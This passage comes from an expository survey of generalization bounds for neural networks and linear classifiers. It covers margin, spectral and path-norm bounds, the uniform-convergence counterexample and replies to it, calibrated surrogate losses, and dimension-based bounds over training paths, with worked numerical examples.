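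error rate ≤ share of training margins below γ + (2/γ) · Rad(F) + 3 · √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

For linear scores with ‖w‖ ≤ W and inputs of norm at most B, the best match to the random signs σᵢ is W/n times the length of σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ. The cross terms in the squared length cancel on average, so the expected length is at most B√n and Rad(F) ≤ WB/√n. With W = 10, B = 1 and n = 50,000, this bound is 0.045. The complexity term, 2Rad(F)/γ, is then about 0.09 at γ = 1, 0.9 at γ = 0.1 and 9 at γ = 0.01. As γ goes to zero, the ramp loss approaches the zero-one loss and the complexity term grows without limit.

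A wider ramp also increases the margin loss on the training set, since more training examples have margins below γ. If 1% of the training margins are below 0.1 and 10% are below 1, the bound on the error rate is 0.92 with γ = 0.1 and 0.21 with γ = 1. The user can choose γ after seeing the margins if the bound is applied to a grid of widths such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4, with δ shared among them. This makes the bound only slightly looser.

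For ten features, the VC term of 0.12 is smaller than the margin term when γ is below about 0.7. For a million features and 50,000 examples, the VC bound is useless, but the margin term is unchanged because it does not depend on the number of features.

The same growth occurs in regression when the target function is nearly discontinuous. Bianchini, Halm and colleagues (2021) study a simulated mass that falls and hits the ground in *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions*. The main term of their bound is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the parameters. For ordinary prediction error, this constant grows like 1/Δt, where Δt is the simulation's time step. They avoid this growth by using a loss that permits small violations of the contact physics and whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded as Δt shrinks.

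### How training affects the bound

Rescaling a linear classifier's weights changes its margins but not its predicted labels. The bound depends on W and γ only through their ratio, so it doesn't change when both are scaled by the same factor. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) stresses that a bound with γ but no weight norms would be invalid, because scaling up the weights would make the bound arbitrarily small without changing the classifier's predictions.

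A network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input is uninformative by itself for the same reason. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note that dividing the scores by this constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decisions. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, after randomising the labels. They also prove that, for two labels, 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a required margin can be learned from a number of examples that does not depend on the size of the network. That number can still be very large, because points at least 2γ apart can take any labels with margin γ under some 1-Lipschitz function, and the number of such points that fit in a region grows exponentially with its dimension.

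Training determines both the norm and the margins, so the bound depends on the optimizer even though the function class does not. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent with the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution (Soudry and colleagues, 2018, cited in *Learning in the Right Directions* by Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026). Among classifiers that get every training example right, this one has the smallest ratio of norm to smallest margin. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether SGD also finds large margins in standard networks.

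Rana and colleagues apply Rademacher complexity to the updates an optimizer can make at one step, instead of to a class of classifiers. This complexity bounds the error from estimating the gradient on a batch. With a smoothness assumption, it also gives a lower bound on how much one update reduces the population risk. It does not bound the generalization gap of the trained model.

### Bounds from the weights of a network

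A weight matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product of the spectral norms over all layers bounds how fast a ReLU network's scores can change with the input. Bartlett and colleagues multiply it by a correction factor, which measures how far each weight matrix is from a fixed reference matrix, and call the result the spectral complexity C. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on the error rate is

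share of training margins below γ + C · √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²) / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

The numbers of layers and units appear explicitly only in logarithms, but the product can still grow exponentially with depth.

The proof covers the class with a finite list of networks, replacing the weight matrices one layer at a time with nearby matrices from a list. An error introduced in one layer grows by at most a factor of the product of the spectral norms of the later layers. Because the ramp loss is Lipschitz, the resulting error in the scores causes at most a proportional error in the loss.

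Bartlett and colleagues tested how well the spectral complexity tracks the difficulty of a task. They did not report the bound as a single number. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but after dividing by the spectral complexity, they found clearly smaller margins for random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the accuracy gap levelled off, but normalising it by the margins removed the growth.

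*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) gives a sharper measure and evaluates it on networks used in practice. The L¹ path-norm is the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path. For suitable norms, it is never larger than the product of the layers' norms, and it can be far smaller. An earlier path-norm bound had a factor of 2^D for a network of depth D. The new proof reduces this factor to roughly √D with a technique from 2018, which applies a contraction argument inside an exponential and takes the logarithm at the end.

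The results on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million training images, were still very poor. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the cross-entropy bound could be informative only if the path-norm were about 10 or less, but it was 1.3 × 10³⁰. For the error rate, even a ramp of width 30, about as large as the largest margins in training, leaves a complexity term of about 8 × 10²⁷. Pruning the network's smallest weights in 19 rounds reduced the path-norm to about 10¹⁷, and for the first 11 rounds the pruned networks were more accurate on test images than the original. One likely reason for the huge values is that the bound allows for an input that activates every path at once.

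### Where these bounds stood in 2025 and 2026

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, still describe norm-based bounds for deep networks as generally vacuous, meaning no better than the trivial bound, and VC bounds as intractable or vacuous. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that norm-based bounds can be negatively correlated with how well networks generalize. The correlation depends on the norm. Experiments cited in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* found a negative correlation for products of layer norms but a positive one for the path-norm.

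There has been more progress on restricted problems. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer. They measure the first layer by how far training moved it from its random starting point, which is often much less than the size of the weights. For a single output, their path-norm is

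|v₁| · ‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + … + |v_k| · ‖w_k − w_k⁰‖

where hidden unit j has input weights wⱼ, initial input weights wⱼ⁰ and output weight vⱼ, and k is the number of hidden units. If the output weights are equal in size and training moves only one unit, this is smaller by a factor of √k than the corresponding product of overall norms.

Lei and Xie report bounds below 1 for heavily overparameterised networks. They train networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. The widest MNIST network has 262,144 hidden units and about 269 million weights, and is trained on 13,007 images. They train with cross-entropy but evaluate with the ramp loss of width 1, because their theorem requires a bounded Lipschitz loss.

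*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) gives a Rademacher bound for deep ReLU classifiers that does not depend explicitly on depth. Earlier analyses usually had a factor exponential in depth because they had to control the Lipschitz constants of all networks near initialization.

Bazinet and colleagues avoid measuring the complexity of the trained network altogether. They find a simpler surrogate model with a good bound of its own and estimate how often the two models disagree on fresh data. For the zero-one loss, the step from one model f to another model h is

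1[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ 1[h(x) ≠ y] + 1[f(x) ≠ h(x)]

where f(x) and h(x) are predicted labels. If the surrogate's error rate is at most 8% and the models disagree on 3% of inputs, the network's error rate is at most 11%, plus an allowance for sampling error. Estimating the disagreement requires no labels. For an L-Lipschitz loss, L times the distance between the scores plays the same role and also requires no labels, whereas their result for other non-Lipschitz losses needs labelled data. They apply the method to image classifiers and to language models, including GPT-2.

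### Can uniform convergence explain generalization at all?

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem lies in uniform convergence itself, even though a better norm might shrink these numbers. They first trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training margins were at least 10. As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the spectral-norm bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data divides the error by 2.7 and multiplies the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

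They then constructed a linear problem in which every two-sided uniform bound fails. Each input x has two parts. The first is 2y · u, where y is the label (1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n for n training examples, so this part determines the label. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions with variance 32/D in each, so its squared length is about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and adds y · x for each training example. The weights on the first part become 2n · u, and the weights on the noise become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The table gives typical margins for n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000.

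| Example | From the first part | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | about −28 |

The error rate on new data is about 0.004%, and the training error is zero. But if the noise in the training set is reversed, the classifier gets every example wrong. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, this reversed copy is as likely a sample as the original. A uniform bound that holds for at least three quarters of all samples must hold for both some training set and its reversed copy. It must therefore cover a classifier with an error rate near 0 on the population and 100% on the sample, so it can't be much below 1. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces.

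The theorem covers the ramp loss for every γ up to 1 as well as the zero-one loss, so the jump in the zero-one loss does not cause the failure. In this problem the weights have norm about 6√n, the inputs have norm about 5.7 and the training margins are about 36, so the complexity term of the linear margin bound is about 1.9 for any n.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres with radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although its error on random test points was small. They conjecture that SGD often finds boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training data.

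Their theorem does not rule out one-sided bounds, which would limit only how far the population risk exceeds the empirical risk, but existing methods bound the difference in both directions. Their results also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with weight decay. The results do not conflict with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence may still fail to explain why a particular algorithm works on a particular distribution.

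### Replies to the objection

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a surrogate close to the learned model. It splits the learned model's expected generalization gap into the surrogate's gap and the differences between the two models in population risk and in empirical risk. In the linear example, a natural surrogate is the learned classifier with its noise weights set to zero, which has few effective parameters and almost the same error rate on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter had also considered this classifier, but objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original works. Negrea and colleagues accept that other tools must handle the differences between the two models.

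Another reply is to restrict the class to models with zero training error. The classifier from the linear example misclassifies every example in the reversed copy, so a restricted bound for that copy need not cover the classifier. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) studies a regression problem in which ordinary uniform bounds based on the norm cannot show any learning, and proves that the restricted version succeeds.

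Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend this to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. For the squared loss, they prove that every w with zero training error and norm at most B has a population risk of at most about B² · E‖x‖²/n. If the noise in the targets has variance s² and the inputs vary in enough directions, the smallest norm that fits the data exactly is close to s · √(n/E‖x‖²). The bound is then about s², the lowest risk any predictor can achieve. With even an extra factor of 2, the bound would no longer show that the risk is near this minimum, and constants of that size are common in Rademacher bounds. The proof relies on Gaussian inputs and does not cover the zero-one loss.

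For classification, *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) distinguishes the maximum-margin solution, which can generalize even where uniform convergence fails, from solutions whose margin is large but not maximal. The usual margin bound can't separate them so sharply, because halving the margin only doubles the bound's complexity term.

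## What a guarantee on the training loss says about the error rate

Because the zero-one loss has a jump, researchers often prove a theorem for the training loss and then use it to draw a conclusion about errors. For cross-entropy, a short inequality bounds the error rate in terms of the loss, but it does not bound the accuracy gap.

### From cross-entropy to errors

If a classifier gets an example wrong, some other label scores at least as high as the right one. The right label's predicted probability p is then at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy −ln p is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. On every other example the cross-entropy is at least 0. Dividing by ln 2 therefore gives a number that is never below the zero-one loss, and averaging over new examples gives

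error rate ≤ test cross-entropy / ln 2

A test cross-entropy of 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means that at most 14.4% of predictions are wrong. The error rate is usually lower, because it reaches this limit only if every error is an exact tie and the classifier is certain of every correct answer.

In the earlier SGD example, the expected loss gap was at most 0.004. If the expected training cross-entropy is 0.10, the expected test cross-entropy is at most 0.104 and the expected error rate is at most 15.0%. The Lipschitz condition applies only to the logistic loss here.

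The inequality bounds each error rate from above, but the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the difference between the error rates. We therefore can't also divide the loss gap by ln 2 and conclude that the accuracy gap is at most 0.6 percentage points.

### Rescaling the scores

Suppose a filter gives every training message a margin of 2. Among new messages, 80% also have margin 2, but the other 20% have margin −2. The training error is 0, so the accuracy gap is 20 percentage points.

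Multiplying all the scores by a constant c > 0 changes no predicted label. Since ln(1 + exp(a)) − ln(1 + exp(−a)) = a, each misclassified message then has a loss 2c higher than a correctly classified one, so the loss gap is 0.2 · 2c = 0.4c.

| c | Training cross-entropy | Test cross-entropy | Loss gap | Accuracy gap | Error rate allowed by the ln 2 inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.004 | 20 points | 99% |
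| 1 | 0.127 | 0.527 | 0.4 | 20 points | 76% |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 4.0 | 4 | 20 points | no limit |

With c = 0.01, the loss gap is as small as the one guaranteed in the SGD example, yet a fifth of new messages get the wrong label. The same happens to any classifier with bounded margins, because near zero the logistic loss is about ln 2 − m/2, and the loss gap shrinks in proportion to c. A small loss gap is informative about errors only if the training loss is small too. As c increases, the test cross-entropy grows without limit while the accuracy stays at 80%.

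### Loss and accuracy moving apart in experiments

Training itself can rescale the scores. *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) splits the change in cross-entropy during training into a part due to growth in the overall scale of the scores and a part due to changes in the scores relative to that scale. Only the second kind of change can alter a predicted label. When the scale is already large, further growth widens the loss gap at a rate determined by the margins by which examples are misclassified. In the table, each unit of c adds 0.4. Cross-entropy on held-out examples can therefore rise late in training even though accuracy on them does not fall.

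Language models show a similar pattern when they train repeatedly on the same text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports on a standard next-token model with a billion parameters, trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving after its validation loss had started to rise. The paper attributes this to the loss depending on the absolute probability of the right text, whereas a multiple-choice answer depends only on which option is most probable. For example, if the loss on the right option rises from 2 to 3 while the loss on a wrong one rises from 2.5 to 4.5, the gap in favor of the right option grows from 0.5 to 1.5.

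Accuracy can also fall while the loss is still falling. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained networks from very small initial weights and found that accuracy rose quickly, then dropped, and recovered only much later. Both training and test accuracy followed this pattern, for fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For linear networks, they prove that high accuracy can appear while the scores and the change in loss are still vanishingly small, much as in the first row of the table. In one synthetic task, in the limit as the initial weights shrink to zero, accuracy rises to 100% during training, falls to 0% and then returns to 100%.

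### Calibrated losses

The ln 2 inequality is weak when labels are noisy. Suppose the less likely label occurs 20% of the time for every input. Then no classifier can have an error rate below 20%, and no model can have a cross-entropy below 0.50, so the inequality never gives an upper bound on the error rate below 72%. A better comparison is between the excess error, which is the error rate minus the lowest any classifier could achieve, and the excess loss, which is the training loss minus the lowest any model could achieve.

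Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when a small excess loss guarantees a small excess error. Let φ(m) be the loss at margin m, and fix an input whose label is +1 with probability η. The expected loss of a score s is

C(s) = η · φ(s) + (1 − η) · φ(−s)

The loss is calibrated if, for every η other than 1/2, the lowest achievable value of C is higher when s must be zero or have the wrong sign. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at m = 0 with a negative derivative. The hinge loss meets this condition because its corner is at m = 1 and its derivative at m = 0 is −1.

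If a convex loss has a corner at zero, minimizing it can lead to the wrong prediction. One of their examples is a decreasing convex loss equal to exp(−m) for positive margins m and exp(−2m) for zero or negative margins. If the label is +1 with probability η = 0.6, the expected loss C is smallest at a score of s = 0. Under the convention that a score of zero means −1, the classifier is wrong 60% of the time, while predicting +1 would be wrong only 40% of the time.

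For a convex, calibrated loss, write H(η) for the lowest achievable value of C and define

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2)

The theorem is that, for every classifier and every data distribution,

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss

The proof starts with a single input, where predicting the less likely label gives an excess error of |2η − 1|. Because φ is convex, a score of the wrong sign has an expected loss of at least φ(0), so the excess loss at that input is at least φ(0) − H(η), which equals ψ(|2η − 1|). Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality because ψ is convex.

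For the hinge loss, C is a straight line between s = −1 and s = 1, and its minimum lies at one of these ends. With η = 0.6, C(s) = 1 − 0.2s, which has its minimum of 0.8 at s = 1. Therefore ψ(0.2) = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. In general ψ(θ) = θ, so the excess error is never more than the excess hinge loss.

For the logistic loss, setting the derivative of C to zero gives s = ln(η/(1 − η)), and the minimum is the entropy −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η). This gives

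ψ(θ) = ½ · [(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)] ≥ θ²/2

The excess error is therefore at most √(2 · excess loss). *Statistical Consistency of Finite-dimensional Unregularized Linear Classification* (2012) uses a looser bound, 4 · √(excess loss). Because of the square root, halving either bound requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Excess error allowed by an excess loss of 0.02 | Excess loss that guarantees an excess error of 1 point |
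|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 2 points | 0.01 |
| Squared hinge, max(0, 1 − m)² | θ² | 14 points | 0.0001 |
| Logistic | as above | 20 points | 0.00005 |
| Exponential, exp(−m) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 20 points | 0.00005 |

No tighter bound based only on the excess loss holds for all distributions. In the worst case for the logistic loss, the two labels are almost equally likely at every input and the scores are just on the wrong side of zero. The bound improves when labels are less noisy. If the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.9, predicting the less likely label at an input gives an excess logistic loss of at least ψ(0.8) = 0.37 there, and the overall excess error is at most 2.2 times the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.02 then limits the excess error to 4.3 percentage points instead of 20.

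We can't compute either excess from a test set, because the lowest achievable loss depends on the unknown distribution. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that if a method's excess loss goes to zero, its excess error does too, and how fast.

### Restricted classes of models

The comparison so far is with the best of all possible classifiers. If the class is restricted, minimising a calibrated loss can select one of the worst classifiers in it. Suppose the classifiers use scores w · x with a single feature x, and 80% of examples have x = 1 and label +1, while 20% have x = 10 and label −1. Any positive w misclassifies only the examples at x = 10, so its error rate is 20%. But the scores there are ten times as large, and the logistic loss penalises those errors so heavily that its minimum is at w ≈ −0.13, where the error rate is 80%.

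Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, study bounds that take the class into account, known as H-consistency bounds, with H for the hypothesis set. They compare a model with the best one in its class. Let E and E_φ be how far the model's error rate and average training loss lie above the lowest values in the class. The bounds have the form

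E + M ≤ Γ(E_φ + M_φ)

where Γ is an increasing, concave function. M and M_φ are the minimizability gaps of the two losses. Each is the lowest average loss that a single model in the class can achieve, minus the average that would be possible if we could pick a different model from the class for each input.

In the example, a separate w for each input could bring both losses to zero, so the gaps are the best values in the class, 0.2 for the zero-one loss and 0.656 for the logistic loss. For this class, Γ is the inverse of ψ. A perfect optimizer would not help, because at the minimum of the logistic loss, where E_φ is 0, the bound allows an error rate of 99% and the actual rate is 80%. Both gaps are zero if the class contains all functions, or in the realizable case, where the class can fit the distribution perfectly.

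Mao and colleagues also prove that the square root is unavoidable for the usual smooth losses. Near zero, a loss with slope φ′(0) and curvature φ″(0) gives

C(s) ≈ φ(0) + θ · φ′(0) · s + φ″(0) · s²/2, where θ = 2η − 1

This parabola's minimum is θ² · φ′(0)² / (2φ″(0)) below φ(0), so ψ grows like θ² whenever the curvature is positive. For the logistic loss, which has slope −1/2 and curvature 1/4 at zero, the drop is again θ²/2. Mao and colleagues extend the result to cross-entropy with any number of labels, for hypothesis classes whose scores can take any real value.

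The hinge loss has a linear rate because it is straight near zero, but it is not smooth because it has a corner elsewhere. In *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) showed that a convex loss can be smooth and still have a linear rate, though many researchers had believed there was a trade-off between the two. For any target loss with finitely many predictions and labels, they construct a convex, smooth training loss whose excess bounds the target's excess up to a constant factor. The construction needs its own rule for turning scores into predictions, and the bound still compares the classifier with all possible classifiers.

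Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give explicit formulas that work with the ordinary rule of picking the highest score. One version for two labels is

1 + 2 ln 2 − m for m ≤ 1, and 2 ln(1 + exp(1 − m)) for m > 1

The two pieces have the same value and the same slope, −1, at m = 1. The loss is convex, 1-Lipschitz and 1/2-smooth in the margin. A linear classifier trained on it therefore meets the conditions of the SGD stability theorem, and the excess error is at most the excess loss, as for the hinge loss. This does not contradict the square-root theorem, which applies only to losses with positive curvature at zero.

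The paper checks the rates on a biased coin that shows +1 with probability 1/2 + δ. With δ = 0.01, predicting −1 has an excess error of 2 percentage points. A score just below zero makes that prediction with an excess logistic loss of only 0.0002. Under the new loss, the same score has an excess of at least 0.02, so a much less precise optimizer can rule it out. The straight part of the new loss has to be wide enough for this to work. If it covers only margins between −τ and τ, the bound becomes the excess loss divided by τ, and for tiny τ the measured rate goes back to the square root.

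Consistency can fail for other targets. The adversarial version of the zero-one loss counts an error if any small change to the input can cause one. The natural surrogate takes the largest training loss over those changes. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions on the class, no useful bound of this kind exists if the underlying loss is convex. It also proves bounds for the nonconvex ramp loss with linear models and networks with one hidden layer.

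### Gradient descent on separable data

Realizable problems avoid the minimizability gaps, and theorists have worked out in detail how linear classifiers train on them. Assume that all inputs have norm at most 1 and that some unit vector w\* gives every example, in the training set and in the population, a margin of at least γ > 0. The logistic loss then has no minimum. Along the ray c · w\*, the loss on each example is at most ln(1 + exp(−cγ)), which goes to zero only as c goes to infinity. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow without bound, while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution.

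The direction converges at only a logarithmic rate in the number of steps T, so margin bounds for the limit apply only after a number of steps exponential in the size of the training set. For realistic values of T, a 2021 result by Shamir bounds the error rate by about 1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n), up to logarithmic factors. This bound is close to optimal.

The growing weights seem to make such a result impossible for the loss itself. If any new example remains misclassified, its logistic loss grows along with the weights, so the test loss can eventually rise while the error rate continues to fall. But the rise is only logarithmic in T. Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, prove that the test loss is at most of order

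ln²T · (1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n))

for both full-batch gradient descent and SGD with a constant step size. Up to logarithms this matches the bound for the error rate, and the ln 2 inequality turns it into one.

Their proof uses stability, like the proof by Hardt and colleagues, whose bound grows in proportion to T at a constant step size. The self-bounding property that Lei and Ying used limits the gradient to a constant times the square root of the loss. The improvement comes from a stronger limit for the logistic loss, whose gradient is at most the loss itself:

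1 / (1 + exp(m)) ≤ ln(1 + exp(−m))

At a loss of 0.0001, smoothness alone limits the slope to 0.007, whereas this inequality limits it to 0.0001. Once the model fits the training set well, even the example that differs between two runs changes the parameters very little. Further training then reduces stability only slightly, and a lower training loss gives a tighter bound on the loss gap.

In this setting, a guarantee on the loss does control the accuracy gap. Each misclassified training example adds at least (ln 2)/n to the average training loss, so the training error is zero once that average falls below (ln 2)/n, which is about 0.000014 for n = 50,000. The accuracy gap then equals the test error rate, which the test loss bounds.

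The logarithms matter in practice. With γ = 0.1 and n = T = 50,000, the two main terms add up to 0.004, but multiplying by ln²T ≈ 117 raises the total to 0.47, ignoring constants. The ln 2 inequality then allows an error rate as high as 68%. With n = T = 50 million, the total is 0.0013 and the error rate is at most 0.2%, again ignoring constants.

The result also depends on how fast the loss falls for large margins. If it falls like m^(−a) instead of exponentially, the weights must grow much further to reach a given training loss, and the bound becomes, for fixed γ and a,

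T^(−a/(2+a)) + T^(2/(2+a)) / n

up to constants. The second term grows as a power of T, so the bound is best at T = n. For a = 2 it is then of order n^(−1/2), while the margin bound for the direction that gradient descent approaches in the limit is only of order n^(−1/3). Schliserman and Koren conclude that stopping early can improve test performance with such losses.

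## Bounds over the whole training path

A bound for the model after exactly 10,000 steps does not cover a run that stops as soon as the training error looks good, because the stopping time then depends on the data. To cover every stopping rule, we can bound the largest gap over the whole training path W, the set of parameter vectors that the optimizer visits, usually after it has come near a minimum:

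G(W) = sup over w in W of [R(w) − Rₛ(w)]

*Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to study this quantity. The way an optimizer moves around a minimum reflects the geometry of that minimum, and a bound for the last model alone ignores this information.

Leroux and colleagues point out in their survey that, for losses between 0 and 1, most bounds on G(W) have the form √((C + I + ln(1/δ))/n), up to constants. Here C measures the complexity of the path, I measures how strongly the path depends on the training data, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. A path is much smaller than the class of all networks of a given size, so C can be small even with millions of parameters. The argument that bounds C uses the Lipschitz condition.

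### Covering the path with balls

Start with N models chosen without looking at the training data, and a loss between 0 and B. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap of any one of them exceeds t with probability at most exp(−2nt²/B²). Adding up the N probabilities shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all N gaps are at most

B · √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

This is no help for a path with infinitely many points, such as a continuous curve. The covering proof therefore picks a finite set of centres such that balls of radius r around them contain the whole path. The covering number N(r) is the smallest number of balls that suffices. If w lies in the ball around the centre w′, then

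R(w) − Rₛ(w) = [R(w′) − Rₛ(w′)] + [R(w) − R(w′)] + [Rₛ(w′) − Rₛ(w)]

The finite bound controls the first bracket. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the parameters, each of the other two is at most Lr. For a path that does not depend on the training data, this gives

G(W) ≤ 2Lr + B · √((ln N(r) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

Suppose the path is a straight line of length 1, with L = B = 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. Then 500 balls of radius r = 0.001 cover the path, and the bound is 0.002 + 0.010 = 0.012. Covering a whole ball of radius 1 in a million dimensions takes at least 1,000^1,000,000 balls of this size, which raises the second term to about 8.3.

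The size of L has little effect on the bound. If L is 1,000 instead of 1, we can reduce r to 0.000001, which keeps 2Lr at 0.002. Covering the line now takes 500,000 balls, but the bound only rises to 0.015 because the number of balls appears inside a logarithm. With the zero-one loss, no choice of r limits the last two brackets, because even very close models can label many examples differently.

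The covering number of a line grows like 1/r as r shrinks, and that of a filled square like 1/r². The box-counting dimension is the exponent in general:

dim(W) = limsup as r → 0 of ln N(r) / ln(1/r)

The dimension need not be a whole number. The Cantor set, formed by repeatedly removing the middle third of every interval, has dimension ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63.

Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, applied this idea to SGD. They model it as a continuous-time random process whose noise can have heavy tails, meaning occasional very large jumps. The dimension of such a path is at most 2 whatever the number of parameters, and heavier tails make it smaller. They use the Hausdorff dimension, a close relative of the box-counting dimension, and assume enough regularity for the two to agree. If d is an upper bound on the dimension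 for every training set, then for large enough n

G(W) ≤ B · √(2d · ln(nL²)/n + ln(1/δ)/n)

With d = 1.5, B = L = 1 and the same n and δ, the bound is 0.027, and with L = 1,000 it is 0.039. The theorem does not specify how large n has to be. A refinement replaces the factor ln n with any function that grows without limit, however slowly, but then L multiplies the whole bound. The evaluated loss may differ from the training loss, but it must be bounded and L-Lipschitz in the parameters, so it can't be the zero-one loss.

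### Paths that depend on the training data

The covering proof used centres chosen independently of the training data, but a real training path depends on that data. Şimşekli and colleagues deal with this in two ways. For the bound above, they assume that the data can take only countably many values, and they cover the union of the paths from all possible training sets. This union does not depend on the actual training set, and its Hausdorff dimension is still at most d because taking a countable union does not increase the dimension.

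Countable unions can, however, increase the box-counting dimension, which is based on the number of balls needed to cover a set. The rational numbers between 0 and 1 are a countable union of single points and have Hausdorff dimension 0, but their box-counting dimension is 1. The regularity assumption rules out such cases, but this is a strong assumption for a union over all training sets.

Their other theorem covers only the path that training actually produced. The centres come from a fixed grid, so the data affect only which grid points the path comes near. The theorem assumes that no event involving both the empirical risks and these grid points is more than M times as likely as it would be if the two were independent. This assumption adds ln M inside the square root. Şimşekli and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

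Later papers use the total mutual information between the training set S and the path W:

I = ln sup over events A of P(A) / P₀(A)

Here P is the actual joint distribution of S and W, and P₀ is the distribution they would have if the path came from a separate, independent training set. An event with probability p under P₀ therefore has probability at most p · exp(I) under P. To keep the failure probability under P at δ, we prove the bound under P₀ with failure probability δ · exp(−I), which replaces ln(1/δ) in the bound with I + ln(1/δ).

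A term like this is necessary. The training path of the classifier that memorises coin-flip labels can consist of a single model, so the path's complexity is zero, but the classifier's accuracy gap is 50 percentage points.

Path bounds also avoid the counterexample of Nagarajan and Kolter, in which a classifier fails on a reversed copy of its training set. A bound for a fixed class must hold for this classifier paired with the reversed copy, whereas a path bound covers only the models that training produces from the actual training set. The information term accounts for how those models depend on that set.

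### Measuring distance by the loss

In 2023, Dupuis and colleagues removed the Lipschitz constant by changing the distance between models. Instead of comparing parameters, they average the difference in loss over the training set:

ρₛ(w, w′) = (1/n) · (|ℓ(w; z₁) − ℓ(w′; z₁)| + … + |ℓ(w; zₙ) − ℓ(w′; zₙ)|)

This is a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different points. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network together with their weights changes the parameter vector but none of the outputs.

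If w and w′ are within r of each other in this distance, their empirical risks differ by at most r, with no assumption about how the loss depends on the parameters. For a fixed set of models, this is enough. Uniform convergence reduces the problem to the Rademacher complexity, which depends only on the losses on the training set. Moving from w to w′ changes the average of the randomly signed losses by at most r, so

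Rad ≤ r + B · √(2 ln N(r)/n)

where N(r) now counts balls in the distance ρₛ.

When the path depends on the data, two models can agree on the training set and disagree everywhere else, so the 2023 proof needs a separate bound on the difference between R(w) and R(w′). It sorts the models on the path by population risk into about √n groups and covers each group separately. Within a group, population risks differ by at most about B/√n, which is 0.0045 for B = 1 and n = 50,000. The drawback is a complicated information term, which is the largest total mutual information between S and the centres of any group. These centres depend on the training data through both the path and the distance.

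The 2024 paper by Dupuis and colleagues simplifies this proof by extending the Rademacher argument to sets of models that depend on the data. This gives a smaller information term and a rate of n^(−1/2) without the extra stability assumption under which the earlier paper obtained n^(−1/3). The bounds still require a Lipschitz loss when they use the ordinary distance between parameters, but not when they use the data-dependent distance.

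The continuity assumption in the 2023 theorems is largely technical. It ensures that the largest gap over an infinite path is a well-defined random variable. On a finite path, the largest gap is always well defined, even without continuity. But even without this assumption, the theorems give no useful bound for the zero-one loss.

### Why the dimension is zero for the zero-one loss

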